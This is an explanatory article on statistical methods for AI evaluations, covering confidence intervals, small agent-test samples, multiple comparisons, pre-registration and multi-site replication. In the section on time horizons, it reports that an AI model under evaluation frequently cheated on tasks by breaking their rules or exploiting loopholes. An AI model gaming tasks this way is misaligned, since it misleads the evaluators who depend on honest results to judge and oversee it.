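Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacement intervals for a single score, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The *Wilson interval* contains the true success rates that are compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. For ten successes out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%. The Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely,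 $s$ successes in $n$ runs give a Beta($s+1$, $n-s+1$) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval never falls below its stated coverage, but it is wider than necessary on average.

The simulations favor the Bayesian method because they draw the true success rates from the same distribution that it uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tested other distributions, including ones where models do very well or very badly, and the Bayesian intervals' coverage generally didn't fall below that of the usual intervals. They agree that the usual interval is fine for thousands of items, but point out that nobody can name the exact size at which it becomes safe. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and works at any size, so there is little reason to use the usual one for single scores.

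### Two tools for small samples

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, takes the Bayesian approach further. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) models runs within items, items within benchmarks and benchmarks within domains, all at once. It uses *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, and pulls harder when the group has few results. If a model solves 2 of 5 biology tasks but about 80% of the tasks in nine other sciences, its biology estimate falls between 40% and 80%.

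HiBayES can give stable estimates with fewer than 20 results per evaluation because it pools results across groups, assuming that the groups resemble one another. If the evaluated model is weak at biology, pooling will hide part of that weakness until there is more data.

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all the items is 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains. The HiBayES estimate is sensible but measures something different, since it weights domains equally instead of items. Averaging the two domain scores would also give this estimate, though a reliable error bar is harder to calculate for so few domains.

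*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used HiBayES to analyse two models' results on cybersecurity tasks. It found that higher temperatures significantly lowered one model's success rate but didn't affect the other's. A plain comparison of averages would have missed this. The analysis also required several judgements. For example, a deeper hierarchy fitted the data slightly worse, and the team chose a narrow prior for the interaction terms partly because the calculation converged more reliably with it.

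The software package *evalstats* chooses statistical methods automatically. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests of 15 to 100 items and selected the methods that performed best for each kind of data. For a single right-or-wrong score, the package uses the Wilson interval. For two models, A and B, tested on the same items, it uses the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary item that only A solves and one that only B solves before calculating the difference. Arawjo found that this interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

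Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results thousands of times to estimate how much the average varies. On paired right-or-wrong data, no version of it reached 95% coverage even at 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness and also advise against the bootstrap, but they disagree with Arawjo about the best replacement.

| | HiBayES | evalstats |
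|---|---|---|
| Approach | Bayesian, with explicit priors | Mostly frequentist, tuned by simulation |
| Choice of method | The user specifies and checks a model | Automatic, with the option to override |
| Best suited to | Nested data from many tasks, settings or models | Comparing a few models or prompts on one set of items |
| Very small samples | Borrows information from similar groups | Reports nothing below 15 items |

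The software page for the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* recommends it only for people who have already explored their data and understand the candidate model. Someone comparing two prompts on 40 items will probably make fewer mistakes with evalstats. But evalstats can't help with only ten runs of an agent, which is a common number because agent tests are expensive.

### An agent test with ten runs

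In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported results for two checkpoints (saved versions) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model can practise attacks. One checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and a later one in 6 of 10, which looks like rapid progress.

The exact 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the later one. *Fisher's exact test* gives a p-value for the difference without a normal approximation. The earlier checkpoint had three successes and the later one had six. If the checkpoints were equally capable, those nine successes would be a random selection from the 20 runs. About 37% of the possible selections are at least as lopsided as 3 and 6, so p is about 0.37 and the difference could easily be luck.

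With only ten runs per checkpoint, the test was unlikely to find a significant difference. The earlier checkpoint succeeded 3 times, so the later one would have needed 9 successes to produce a p-value below 0.05. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. For 80% power, the institute would have needed roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint by the normal approximation, and closer to 50 with Fisher's test.

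The ten runs still provide some evidence. With a flat prior for each checkpoint, the probability that the later one has the higher success rate is about 90%. This estimate assumes that all success rates are equally likely beforehand and that the two checkpoints are unrelated. It doesn't contradict the p-value, which measures something different. The runs also show that both checkpoints can complete the range, since each did so at least three times. Success rates on other networks remain unknown because the runs tested only one range.

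### What zero successes rule out

If an agent fails on all ten runs, its success rate may still be well above zero. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent run fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures don't rule out at that level:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
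|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of one in four. When all n runs fail, 3/n is a good approximation of the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate if n is at least 30. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized this bound for medicine in 1983.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works for a security company's research lab, asks how much a perfect record in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, should change beliefs about the model. A record of 520 prompts without a harmful reply is 0.77 times as likely from a model that produces harm on 0.1% of prompts as from one that does so on 0.05%, so it barely helps to tell the two apart. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds by a factor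 of ten. A test of moderate size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

Kaur also shows that the quality of the attempt can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure then shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of nine. If the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Likewise, in tests of ability, a run of failures is strong evidence that a model lacks a skill only if a model with the skill would probably have succeeded in that harness. If the harness omits a tool that the task requires, even 299 failures are no evidence of what the model could do with the tool.

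All these bounds assume independent runs of one task. Thirty failures on each of ten tasks don't count as 300 independent failures in a claim about other tasks, because those ten may be unusually hard.

### When the long tasks run out

METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was imprecise because the evaluation had too few long tasks. In May 2026, METR put the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set were 16 hours or longer.

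The other 223 tasks do little to locate the task length at which a strong model starts to fail more often than it succeeds, because it solves most of the short ones. If it solved 3 of the 5 longest tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate at that length would run from 15% to 95%, so its horizon could be well below or well above 16 hours. Repeated runs of the same five tasks would hardly help.

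METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also said that its June figures, published with a post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust. A better estimate requires more long tasks, which are slow and expensive to time.

### Many comparisons at once

Comparing every pair among eight models or prompts takes 28 comparisons. If there are no real differences and the comparisons are independent, testing each at the 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76% chance of at least one false positive. In practice the pairs overlap, so the comparisons aren't independent and the chance is usually somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

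The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 28 comparisons, each needs a p-value of 0.0018 or less, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ rises from 1.96 to 3.12. This doubles the number of items in Miller's first example, from 969 to about 1,940. If the evaluator cares only whether any of seven new prompts beats the existing one, there are just seven comparisons, and the test needs about 1.6 times the original 969 items. Deciding which comparisons matter before running the evaluation can therefore reduce the number of items needed.

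Arawjo demonstrates the problem using eight prompts that ask a small model to sort customer-support messages. All eight prompts ran on 120 messages, so he could repeatedly draw 20 at random and check each conclusion against the full set. Choosing the prompt with the highest score on 20 messages led to an inferior prompt 43% of the time. Even after a correction for multiple comparisons, at least one of the 28 pairwise bootstrap intervals missed the true difference in about 90% of the draws. With evalstats, this happened in 0.6% of the draws.

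The drawback is that evalstats almost never reaches a conclusion with 20 messages. It could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% when it had 80 messages. Twenty messages don't contain enough information to rank eight prompts, whatever the method.

Partial pooling shrinks extreme estimates towards the average, which makes spurious large differences rarer. Luettgau and colleagues claim that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons because a single model estimates everything simultaneously, but a joint model with flat, unconnected priors would produce about as many false positives as separate tests. How much partial pooling helps depends on the priors and on whether the compared groups are similar, so an evaluator who relies on it instead of a correction should simulate data with no differences and count the false positives.

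### Showing that two models are equally good

Sometimes an evaluator wants to show that there is no difference, for instance that a cheaper version of a model is as good as the original. A p-value above 0.05 can't establish this, because a small enough test will produce one for almost any pair of models.

A *test of equivalence* starts from a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The evaluator declares the models equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. If the models really are equal, the margin is 3 points and the variance is that of Miller's first example, the test needs about 1,060 items for 80% power. Showing that two models are equivalent within a margin therefore takes about as many items as detecting a difference of that size.

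In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues instead declare two models equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely within the wider one. A small sample for one model makes this more likely because it widens that model's interval. If model A scores 50% on 10,000 items, its interval runs from 49% to 51%. If model B succeeds on 6 of 10, its Bayesian interval runs from about 31% to 83%. This contains A's interval, so the models count as equivalent even though B could be 30 points better.

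The rule that two models differ only if their intervals don't overlap is too strict. With equal standard errors and independent results, two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 is enough for a significant difference. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends this rule. The rule rarely produces false positives, but it misses some real differences, especially in paired comparisons. The evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference itself, whether or not the comparison is paired.

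### The objection that adequate samples cost too much

A thousand items with several runs each may be affordable for short questions, but Luettgau and colleagues note that a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars in model usage fees. At $200 a run, running Miller's 969 items once would cost $193,800 per model. Even HELM, a collection of tests made up mostly of short questions, cost over $10,000 per model in 2022, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (2024).

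An evaluation can use fewer questions if it chooses more informative ones. *tinyBenchmarks* selects 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions so that success or failure on each predicts results on many others. Its estimates of accuracy on the full benchmark were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 for 100 random questions when the model's true score is 84%. The selection relies on patterns in how earlier models failed, so the estimate can be misleading for a model with an unusual profile, such as one trained for a single subject. The method also still estimates only accuracy on MMLU.

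Adaptive testing chooses the items during the test, as many school examinations do:

1. Estimate every item's difficulty from the results of earlier models.
2. Start the new model on items of middling difficulty.
3. After each answer, update the estimate of the model's ability.
4. Give it next the item on which its estimated chance of success is closest to 50%.
5. Stop when the interval for its ability is narrow enough.

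In the simplest version of item response theory, the information an answer gives about a model's ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.0475 when $p$ is 95%, so one well-matched item gives about as much information as five easy ones. Choosing items to match each model's ability therefore saves the most items on old benchmarks where strong models solve nearly everything. But two models will then answer different items, so comparing them depends on the difficulty estimates being right for both.

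An evaluator can also adjust the number of runs as results come in. *Don't Pass@k* adds runs until the intervals reach a width fixed in advance, and reports that this gave stable rankings on competition mathematics with far fewer samples than the usual measures. But stopping as soon as a difference looks significant produces more false positives. Checking for a p-value below 0.05 after each of five equal batches raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a good way to check a stopping rule. It lets every test continue to 2,000 trials, then repeats the analysis on only the trials before the rule would have stopped the test, to see whether the conclusions change.

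Where human grading is the main expense, AI graders can stretch a small number of human marks. The method, *prediction-powered inference*, estimates the AI grader's bias from a random sample that people have also marked, and corrects the full set of AI marks accordingly. With $N_{\text{lab}}$ human marks among $N$ items, and a correlation of $\rho$ between human and AI marks, Arawjo gives the equivalent number of human marks as

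$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N)}.$$

If people mark 50 of 1,000 items and $\rho^2$ is 0.4, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 81 human marks alone. The correction is necessary even when the AI grader seems excellent. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, uncorrected AI marks produced the most false positives when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level many researchers would consider high enough to rely on the grader alone.

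These methods reduce the amount of testing needed for a given precision, often by a lot, but they work best where evaluators already have many items and many earlier results. Long agent tasks may offer only a handful of items to select from and few earlier model results for estimating their difficulty. Evaluators can still publish the minimum detectable difference alongside the score, so that readers don't conclude that nothing changed when the test could only have detected a change of at least 30 points.

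## Fixing the plan before seeing the results

Standard errors and sample sizes are calculated as if the evaluator would have reported the result whatever it was. Suppose the developer of the invented mathematics model tries ten wordings of the instructions on the 200 problems, gets scores from 81.5% to 86.5%, and announces the 86.5%. The usual confidence interval around that score doesn't account for the other nine attempts. *Pre-registration* means recording an evaluation's plan, with a date, before anyone sees the results, so that readers can tell a planned result from one picked afterwards.

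### What the best of several attempts is worth

Suppose that $K$ variants of a model are equally good and that their scores on one benchmark differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that one draw from a standard normal distribution is at most $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ its density. The highest of $K$ draws is at most $z$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^K$. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest draw, and its average is

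$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz.$$

A developer who reports only the best variant therefore gains $\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\max]$ on average.

| Variants tried | E[max] | Expected gain with 1.5 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 points |

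Noise of 1.5 points is realistic. All the variants are tested on the same items, so an easy set of items raises every score and doesn't add to $\sigma$. On the invented test, with a variance between runs of 0.05, chance alone gives a $\sigma$ of $\sqrt{0.05/200}$, or about 1.6 points.

If the variants really differ, choosing the best one is a sensible way to build a better model, but the winner's score is still too high. Suppose the true abilities of ten variants have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the noise in their scores has the same standard deviation. The winner will score about 3.3 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be luck. On average, a retest on new items will cut the lead in half.

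According to Messing, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) documented that Meta tested 27 private variants of its Llama 4 model on the voting site Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the highest-scoring one. Providers could also withdraw scores from unfavourable runs. If the 27 variants had been equally good, the highest score would have exceeded their true level by about 2.0 standard deviations of noise on average. Messing puts this at roughly 40% more than the excess from ten variants, but calculating the expected maximum gives 30%. The variants probably did differ, so some of the winner's lead may have been real, but readers can't tell how much from the published score.

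Developers gain less from this practice when the test is less noisy. Messing simulated a developer who submits ten variants to a test that AI graders mark from 1 to 5, and found an average gain of 0.26 points. Averaging over five prompts and three graders cut the gain by 46%. Using eight prompts with a single grader cut it by only 12%, because most of the noise in that task came from the graders.

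### Choices that leave no trace

A developer can also search through prompts, settings, exclusions and scoring rules. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists more than two dozen such choices, from the model version and the number of tool calls to the treatment of refusals. Most have no obvious default, and published papers rarely mention the alternatives their authors tried.

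To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for *anchoring*, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 combinations. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ran from below 0 to above 1. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between models and between questions. But someone who wanted to report human-like anchoring, or no anchoring, could have found a defensible set-up that produced either result.

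Excluding a small amount of data can change a ranking. Messing cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena by removing fewer than 10 of roughly 60,000 votes.

The choice of benchmarks affected conclusions about DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it performed about as well as leading US models released two months earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST (CAISI, 2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's table shows how both conclusions are possible. On its five science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 averages 91% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 89%. On the other four, which cover cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning, V4 averages 49% and Opus 62%.

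CAISI reports that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. Two of the nine were held-out tests, and the team reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. These are good reasons to give CAISI's estimate more weight than the developer's. But CAISI doesn't link to a dated plan, so outsiders have to trust its account. One of its charts also shows only the benchmarks on which V4 lags. The eight-month estimate doesn't have that problem because it comes from a fit to 16 benchmarks, but it depends on giving five subject areas equal weight, a choice that a full plan would also fix in advance.

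### One model, three time horizons

A single scoring rule can matter more than any of these choices. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. R&D World reports that the model's time horizon depended on how those attempts were treated.

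| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

An evaluator who chose how to count cheating after seeing these figures could make the model look ordinary or far ahead of its rivals. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it released all three figures and considers none of them robust. Releasing all three is better than reporting 11.3 hours alone.

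Each rule measures something different. Suppose a model cheats on six of ten long tasks and honestly solves three of the other four. Counting the six as failures gives 30%, which measures how often the model delivers legitimate work. Counting them as successes gives 90%, although nobody knows whether the model could have solved those six honestly. Discarding them gives 75%, but from only four tasks, which may be the ones where cheating was hardest or least necessary. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the same problem at METR, where discarding the attempts meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks.

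The plan needs to define cheating, name who will look for it, and state how to score it. It should also list the alternative calculations and set how far apart their results can be before the evaluator declines to give a single figure. Fixing these rules prevents the evaluator from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without a loophole. To find that out, the evaluator has to close the loophole and run the tasks again.

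OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post because it drew on confidential information. A published, dated plan would also let readers check whether any promised analyses were removed during such a review.

### PREP-Eval, stage by stage

In *PREP-Eval* (2026), Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out a six-stage protocol for planning, registering and reporting an evaluation. They adapted its structure from a standard procedure for data-mining projects and borrowed the practice of pre-registration from medicine and psychology.

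1. **Goals and objectives.** The team writes down why it is doing the evaluation and who will use the result. It then turns that purpose into a technical objective, such as a score with an interval of a stated width, and checks its budget, staff and access to the model.
2. **Evaluation design.** The team reviews the available methods, chooses among them for better reasons than popularity, and specifies the analysis and the main quantity to estimate.
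3. **Project plan.** It puts all this in one document, collects comments and files the plan in a repository that records the date. The plan can be public or private.
4. **Data collection.** It tries out the set-up on a small scale, records any changes and then runs the full evaluation.
5. **Data analysis.** It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis, quantifies the uncertainty and tests its assumptions.
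6. **Conclusions and review.** It files the final report beside the original plan and explains every deviation.

In stage five, Carro and colleagues put exploration first and allow the team to adjust the analysis plan if it finds unexpected patterns. This order is a weakness because the team can drift towards the analysis that gives the nicest result, even if it discloses the change. It is safer to run the planned analysis first, exactly as written, and then explore. The small-scale trial in stage four should likewise use items that won't count in the final score.

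Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases. Five apply it retrospectively to published studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so the cases can't show whether the protocol makes results more accurate. The evidence for pre-registration comes mostly from other fields. Vaccaro recounts a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. The originals reported significant results 97% of the time, but the repeats did so only 36% of the time. Psychologists who pre-register tend to report smaller effects and more null results. That fits the idea that plans reduce selective reporting, although researchers who volunteer to pre-register may also be more careful in other ways.

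### A short plan, written out

The following plan is invented. It compares two models, A and B, on the word problems in the 40 textbooks from the earlier example.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model A solves more school word problems than model B. |
| Estimand | The difference between the shares of all word problems in the 40 textbooks that A and B solve on a first attempt, without a calculator. |
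| Items | A published script draws 1,200 problems at random, plus 100 others for development. |
| Runs | Each model gets one run per problem, at its default temperature. Three wordings of the instructions each cover a random third of the problems. The plan names both snapshots. |
| Elicitation budget | The team spends up to 40 hours and $2,000 on each model, using only the development problems, and then locks the settings. |
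| Exclusions | Two reviewers who haven't seen any model answers remove problems with faulty answer keys. The team repeats a run up to twice after a server error. Refusals, time-outs and looked-up answers count as failures. |
| Analysis | The team calculates the paired difference with a 95% interval, then repeats the calculation without the problems on which either model looked up an answer. |
| Decision rule | "A is better" if the whole interval is above zero. "No difference that matters" if the 90% interval lies within 3 points of zero. Otherwise "inconclusive". |

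The sample size of 1,200 problems comes from a power calculation for detecting a 3-point difference, using the variance from the earlier 200-problem comparison. Giving both models the same budget prevents a developer from tuning its own model for weeks while running the rival's with default settings.

The exclusion rule matters because reviewers can usually find something wrong with a question. Suppose A scores 84% and B 80%, and there are 60 problems that A fails and B solves. If the reviewers looked only at those 60 and removed 20 as "ambiguous", the difference would rise from 4 to 5.8 points. Each removal might be defensible, but the reviewers would not have checked the problems that A solved for ambiguity.

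### Other templates

Vaccaro's template covers only behavioural experiments on AI agents, so it is narrower than PREP-Eval, but it is stricter about settings. For the invented plan, it would require the full text of every prompt, the exact model versions, the limits on output and retries, and the rules for extracting an answer from the model's reply. If an AI model grades the answers, its version and instructions must be included too. The researcher also has to disclose the pilot history (how many prompts and models they had already tried) and attest that data collection hasn't begun. Evaluations of general ability would also benefit from disclosing pilot history, because a plan written after fifteen trial runs is weaker evidence than one written before any.

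NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, the first two practices are to define clear objectives and then select benchmarks that meet them, which is the same order as in PREP-Eval. The practices are voluntary, and readers can verify that an evaluator followed this order only if the evaluator filed a dated record.

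Better reporting after a run can't make up for the lack of a plan fixed beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published results in a common format, and leaves commitments made before a run to pre-registration. In its collection of about 100,000 results, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers seldom have a second party's result that might expose selective reporting in the first.

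### Elicitation has to adapt to the model

Evaluators can't know in advance which prompt or tools will suit a new model. If they fix the prompt before anyone has tried the model, they may choose a bad one and underestimate what the model can do. For a dangerous ability, an underestimate can be worse than an overestimate.

The solution is to fix the procedure and the budget, rather than the prompt, in advance. The evaluator adapts freely on the development items, locks the settings and then runs the test items once. If a poor prompt does well on the development items by chance, the final score may be lower than the model could achieve, but the search won't have inflated it. Vaccaro's template also allows conditional rules, such as giving the model more context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20% and replacing easy items with harder ones if it is above 90%.

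When tasks are scarce, setting some aside for development makes the results less precise. An evaluator with 30 long agent tasks who sets aside 10 has 20 left for the test, which raises the standard error by about 22%. Developing on shorter tasks that need the same tools may be better. If the model then fails a test task because of an obvious fault in the harness, the evaluator can fix the fault and report the second attempt separately.

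### Published plans can leak the test

A developer might learn from a public plan what to train for. The evaluator can avoid most of this risk by describing how a script will draw the test items without listing them. Carro and colleagues also allow teams to remove sensitive details or to share the plan only with a trusted third party or review board.

An evaluator can also seal the plan by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of its file, a short computed string that changes if anyone alters a single character. After the evaluation, the evaluator releases the file, and anyone can check that it produces the same string. A dishonest evaluator could seal ten plans and release only the one that suited the results, so the registry should show how many plans each evaluator has sealed.

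An outside body can also keep the test data. In NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, data providers supply a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and NIST applies the same metrics and scoring to every model (NIST, 2026). This takes several choices away from the developer. NIST also promises a public leaderboard that gives the uncertainty of each score (NIST, 2026).

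The programme is still very small. It began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model. PYMNTS reports that NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results. Secret data also don't prevent the best-of-$K$ problem. A developer who could submit 27 variants to a secret test and withdraw 26 of the scores would gain just as much from luck, so the organiser needs to limit submissions or publish every score.

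### Plans can be ignored, or written afterwards

An evaluator can run everything first and then register the version that worked. This is especially easy in AI experiments because a repeat may take only minutes. Horton and colleagues (2023) concluded that pre-registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap repeats make it more likely that evaluators will search through many versions without disclosing it, so pre-registration is more useful. Publishing the code, another common suggestion, lets others reproduce the final result but doesn't reveal the attempts that came before it.

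Vaccaro has the better argument about hidden searches, but when runs are cheap, the evaluator can also list every reasonable prompt and setting in advance, run them all, and report the whole range of results. This gives readers more information than registering a single combination would. It isn't feasible for agent tasks that cost hundreds of dollars a run, where the evaluator may only be able to afford a plan for one set-up.

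Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about the pilots they have run, and gives no figures on how often researchers keep to registered plans. Outside review makes cheating harder because, as Carro and colleagues point out, someone who has already collected the data risks having to collect them again if reviewers can demand changes to the plan. An auditor could also compare the plan's date with the dated usage records that the company hosting the model usually keeps.

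Honest evaluators sometimes have to depart from their plans too. Suppose the team in the invented comparison discovers halfway through that the harness cuts off long answers from model A. A useful log entry would include the date, the fault, the repair and whether anyone had already seen the scores. The report would then include the result with and without the repair. Readers have more reason to trust the repaired result if the team found the fault before it knew which model was ahead and also checked model B's answers for the same fault.

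## Repeating an evaluation at independent sites

A plan fixed in advance stops an evaluator from picking a flattering result, but it does not protect against a bug in the evaluator's harness. A *site* is an organisation that runs an evaluation with its own staff, harness and access to the model. When a second site gets the same result, a bug or a lucky setting is less likely to explain it, by an amount that depends on what the two sites share.

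### What a repeat can reveal

Suppose that a second site wants to check the invented score of 84% on 200 mathematics problems.

| What the second site does | What a different score may reveal | What the same score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the original code | Missing settings, a change in the model, luck between runs, a reporting mistake | Any fault in the code, since the rerun repeats it |
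| Builds its own harness from the written protocol and uses the same 200 problems | Scoring bugs, tight limits on answers, gaps in the protocol | Whether these problems are unusual or the model saw them in training |
| Tests the same claim on newly drawn problems | Contamination, or an unrepresentative first set | Whether problems of this kind measure the construct at all |

Rerunning the code is the check that takes the least effort, and it should come first. If a site changes the harness and the problems at the same time and the score drops to 76%, researchers can't tell which change caused the drop.

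Repeated runs can give consistent results that are still wrong. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two faulty tasks in a set of hacking challenges. The instructions for one named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a result. Two models failed the other task on all ten attempts each, probably because the test computer couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. More runs on the same computer would have produced the same failures. Testers at another site with their own set-up might have found the download fault, but they would have received the wrong file name with the task.

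### Psychology's Many Labs projects

Psychologists have the most experience repeating one study at many sites. In the first Many Labs project, which Klein and colleagues published in 2014, research teams used a shared script to test 13 published effects on 36 separate samples totaling 6,344 people. Ten effects appeared consistently, one received weak support, and two did not appear, including a reported shift toward conservatism after people briefly saw the American flag.

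The second project, from 2018, covered 28 effects with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Reviewers approved the protocols before anyone collected data, and each sample tested about half of the effects. Fifteen of the 28 effects were statistically significant in the original direction. The median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the repeats.

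If a single laboratory fails to reproduce an effect, the original finding may be false, or it may hold only for some kinds of people. Many Labs could separate these explanations because it had dozens of samples for each effect. In both projects, results varied much more between effects than between samples, and an effect that failed tended to fail nearly everywhere. That counts against the common defence that a failed replication used the wrong participants. But the laboratories shared their materials, so some of their agreement may come from shared flaws, such as a badly worded question.

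Psychology laboratories that repeat a study recruit different people, but sites that repeat an AI evaluation can test exactly the same model. When they do, any disagreement between their results must come from their items, harnesses, graders, access to the model or chance.

### The random-effects model

The usual way to combine results from several sites is a *random-effects model*, which treats the sites as a sample from a larger population of possible sites. The result $y_j$ at site $j$ is

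$$y_j = \mu + u_j + e_j,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all possible sites, $u_j$ is the site effect, with variance $\tau^2$, and $e_j$ is the sampling error.

In a hypothetical example, five sites test the same model on school mathematics. Each site draws its own sample of about 450 problems and builds its own harness. The sites report accuracies of 74%, 76%, 80%, 78% and 72%, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

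1. The mean of the five scores is 76.
2. The scores differ from the mean by −2, 0, 4, 2 and −4. The squares add up to 40, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of sites) gives a variance of 10.
3. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of 2² = 4. The remaining 6 is the estimate of $\tau^2$, so site effects have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.
4. The standard error of the mean is √(10/5), or 1.4 points.

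An evaluator who ignored the site effects would compute a standard error of 2/√5 = 0.9 points, which is too small. The next table compares the resulting intervals. Its last two rows use a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five sites give only a rough estimate of the variance.

| Quantity | Variance | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, ignoring site effects | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.9 | 74 to 78 |
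| Mean over all possible sites | (6 + 4)/5 = 2 | 1.4 | 72 to 80 |
| Score that a new site will report | 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 | 3.5 | 66 to 86 |

The interval for a new site is the widest because it has to account for that site's own effect and sampling error as well as the uncertainty about the mean. A school that plans to run the model in its own software is effectively a new site, so an interval for the mean would understate the uncertainty about the school's result.

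Five sites are also too few to estimate $\tau^2$ well. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of the site effects runs from 0 to about 9 points. The five scores therefore give some evidence that sites differ, but they don't show by how much.

Adding sites would help more than adding problems at each site. Quadrupling the number of problems at each of the five sites would reduce the standard error of the mean from 1.4 to 1.2 points, and no number of problems could bring it below 1.1. Spreading the same total number of runs over 20 sites would reduce it to 0.7.

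All this assumes that each site draws its own problems. If the five sites instead use one shared set, an easy set raises all five scores together. Suppose 3 of the 4 units of sampling variance come from the choice of problems and 1 from luck between runs. The variance between the sites' scores would not include the 3 shared units, so its expected value would be 6 + 1 = 7, and an evaluator who treated the scores as independent would report a standard error of √(7/5), or 1.2 points. The correct standard error for mathematics problems in general is √(3 + 7/5), or 2.1, and no number of sites could reduce it below √3, or 1.7. Shared graders and software have the same effect, because a fault in them moves every site's score in the same direction.

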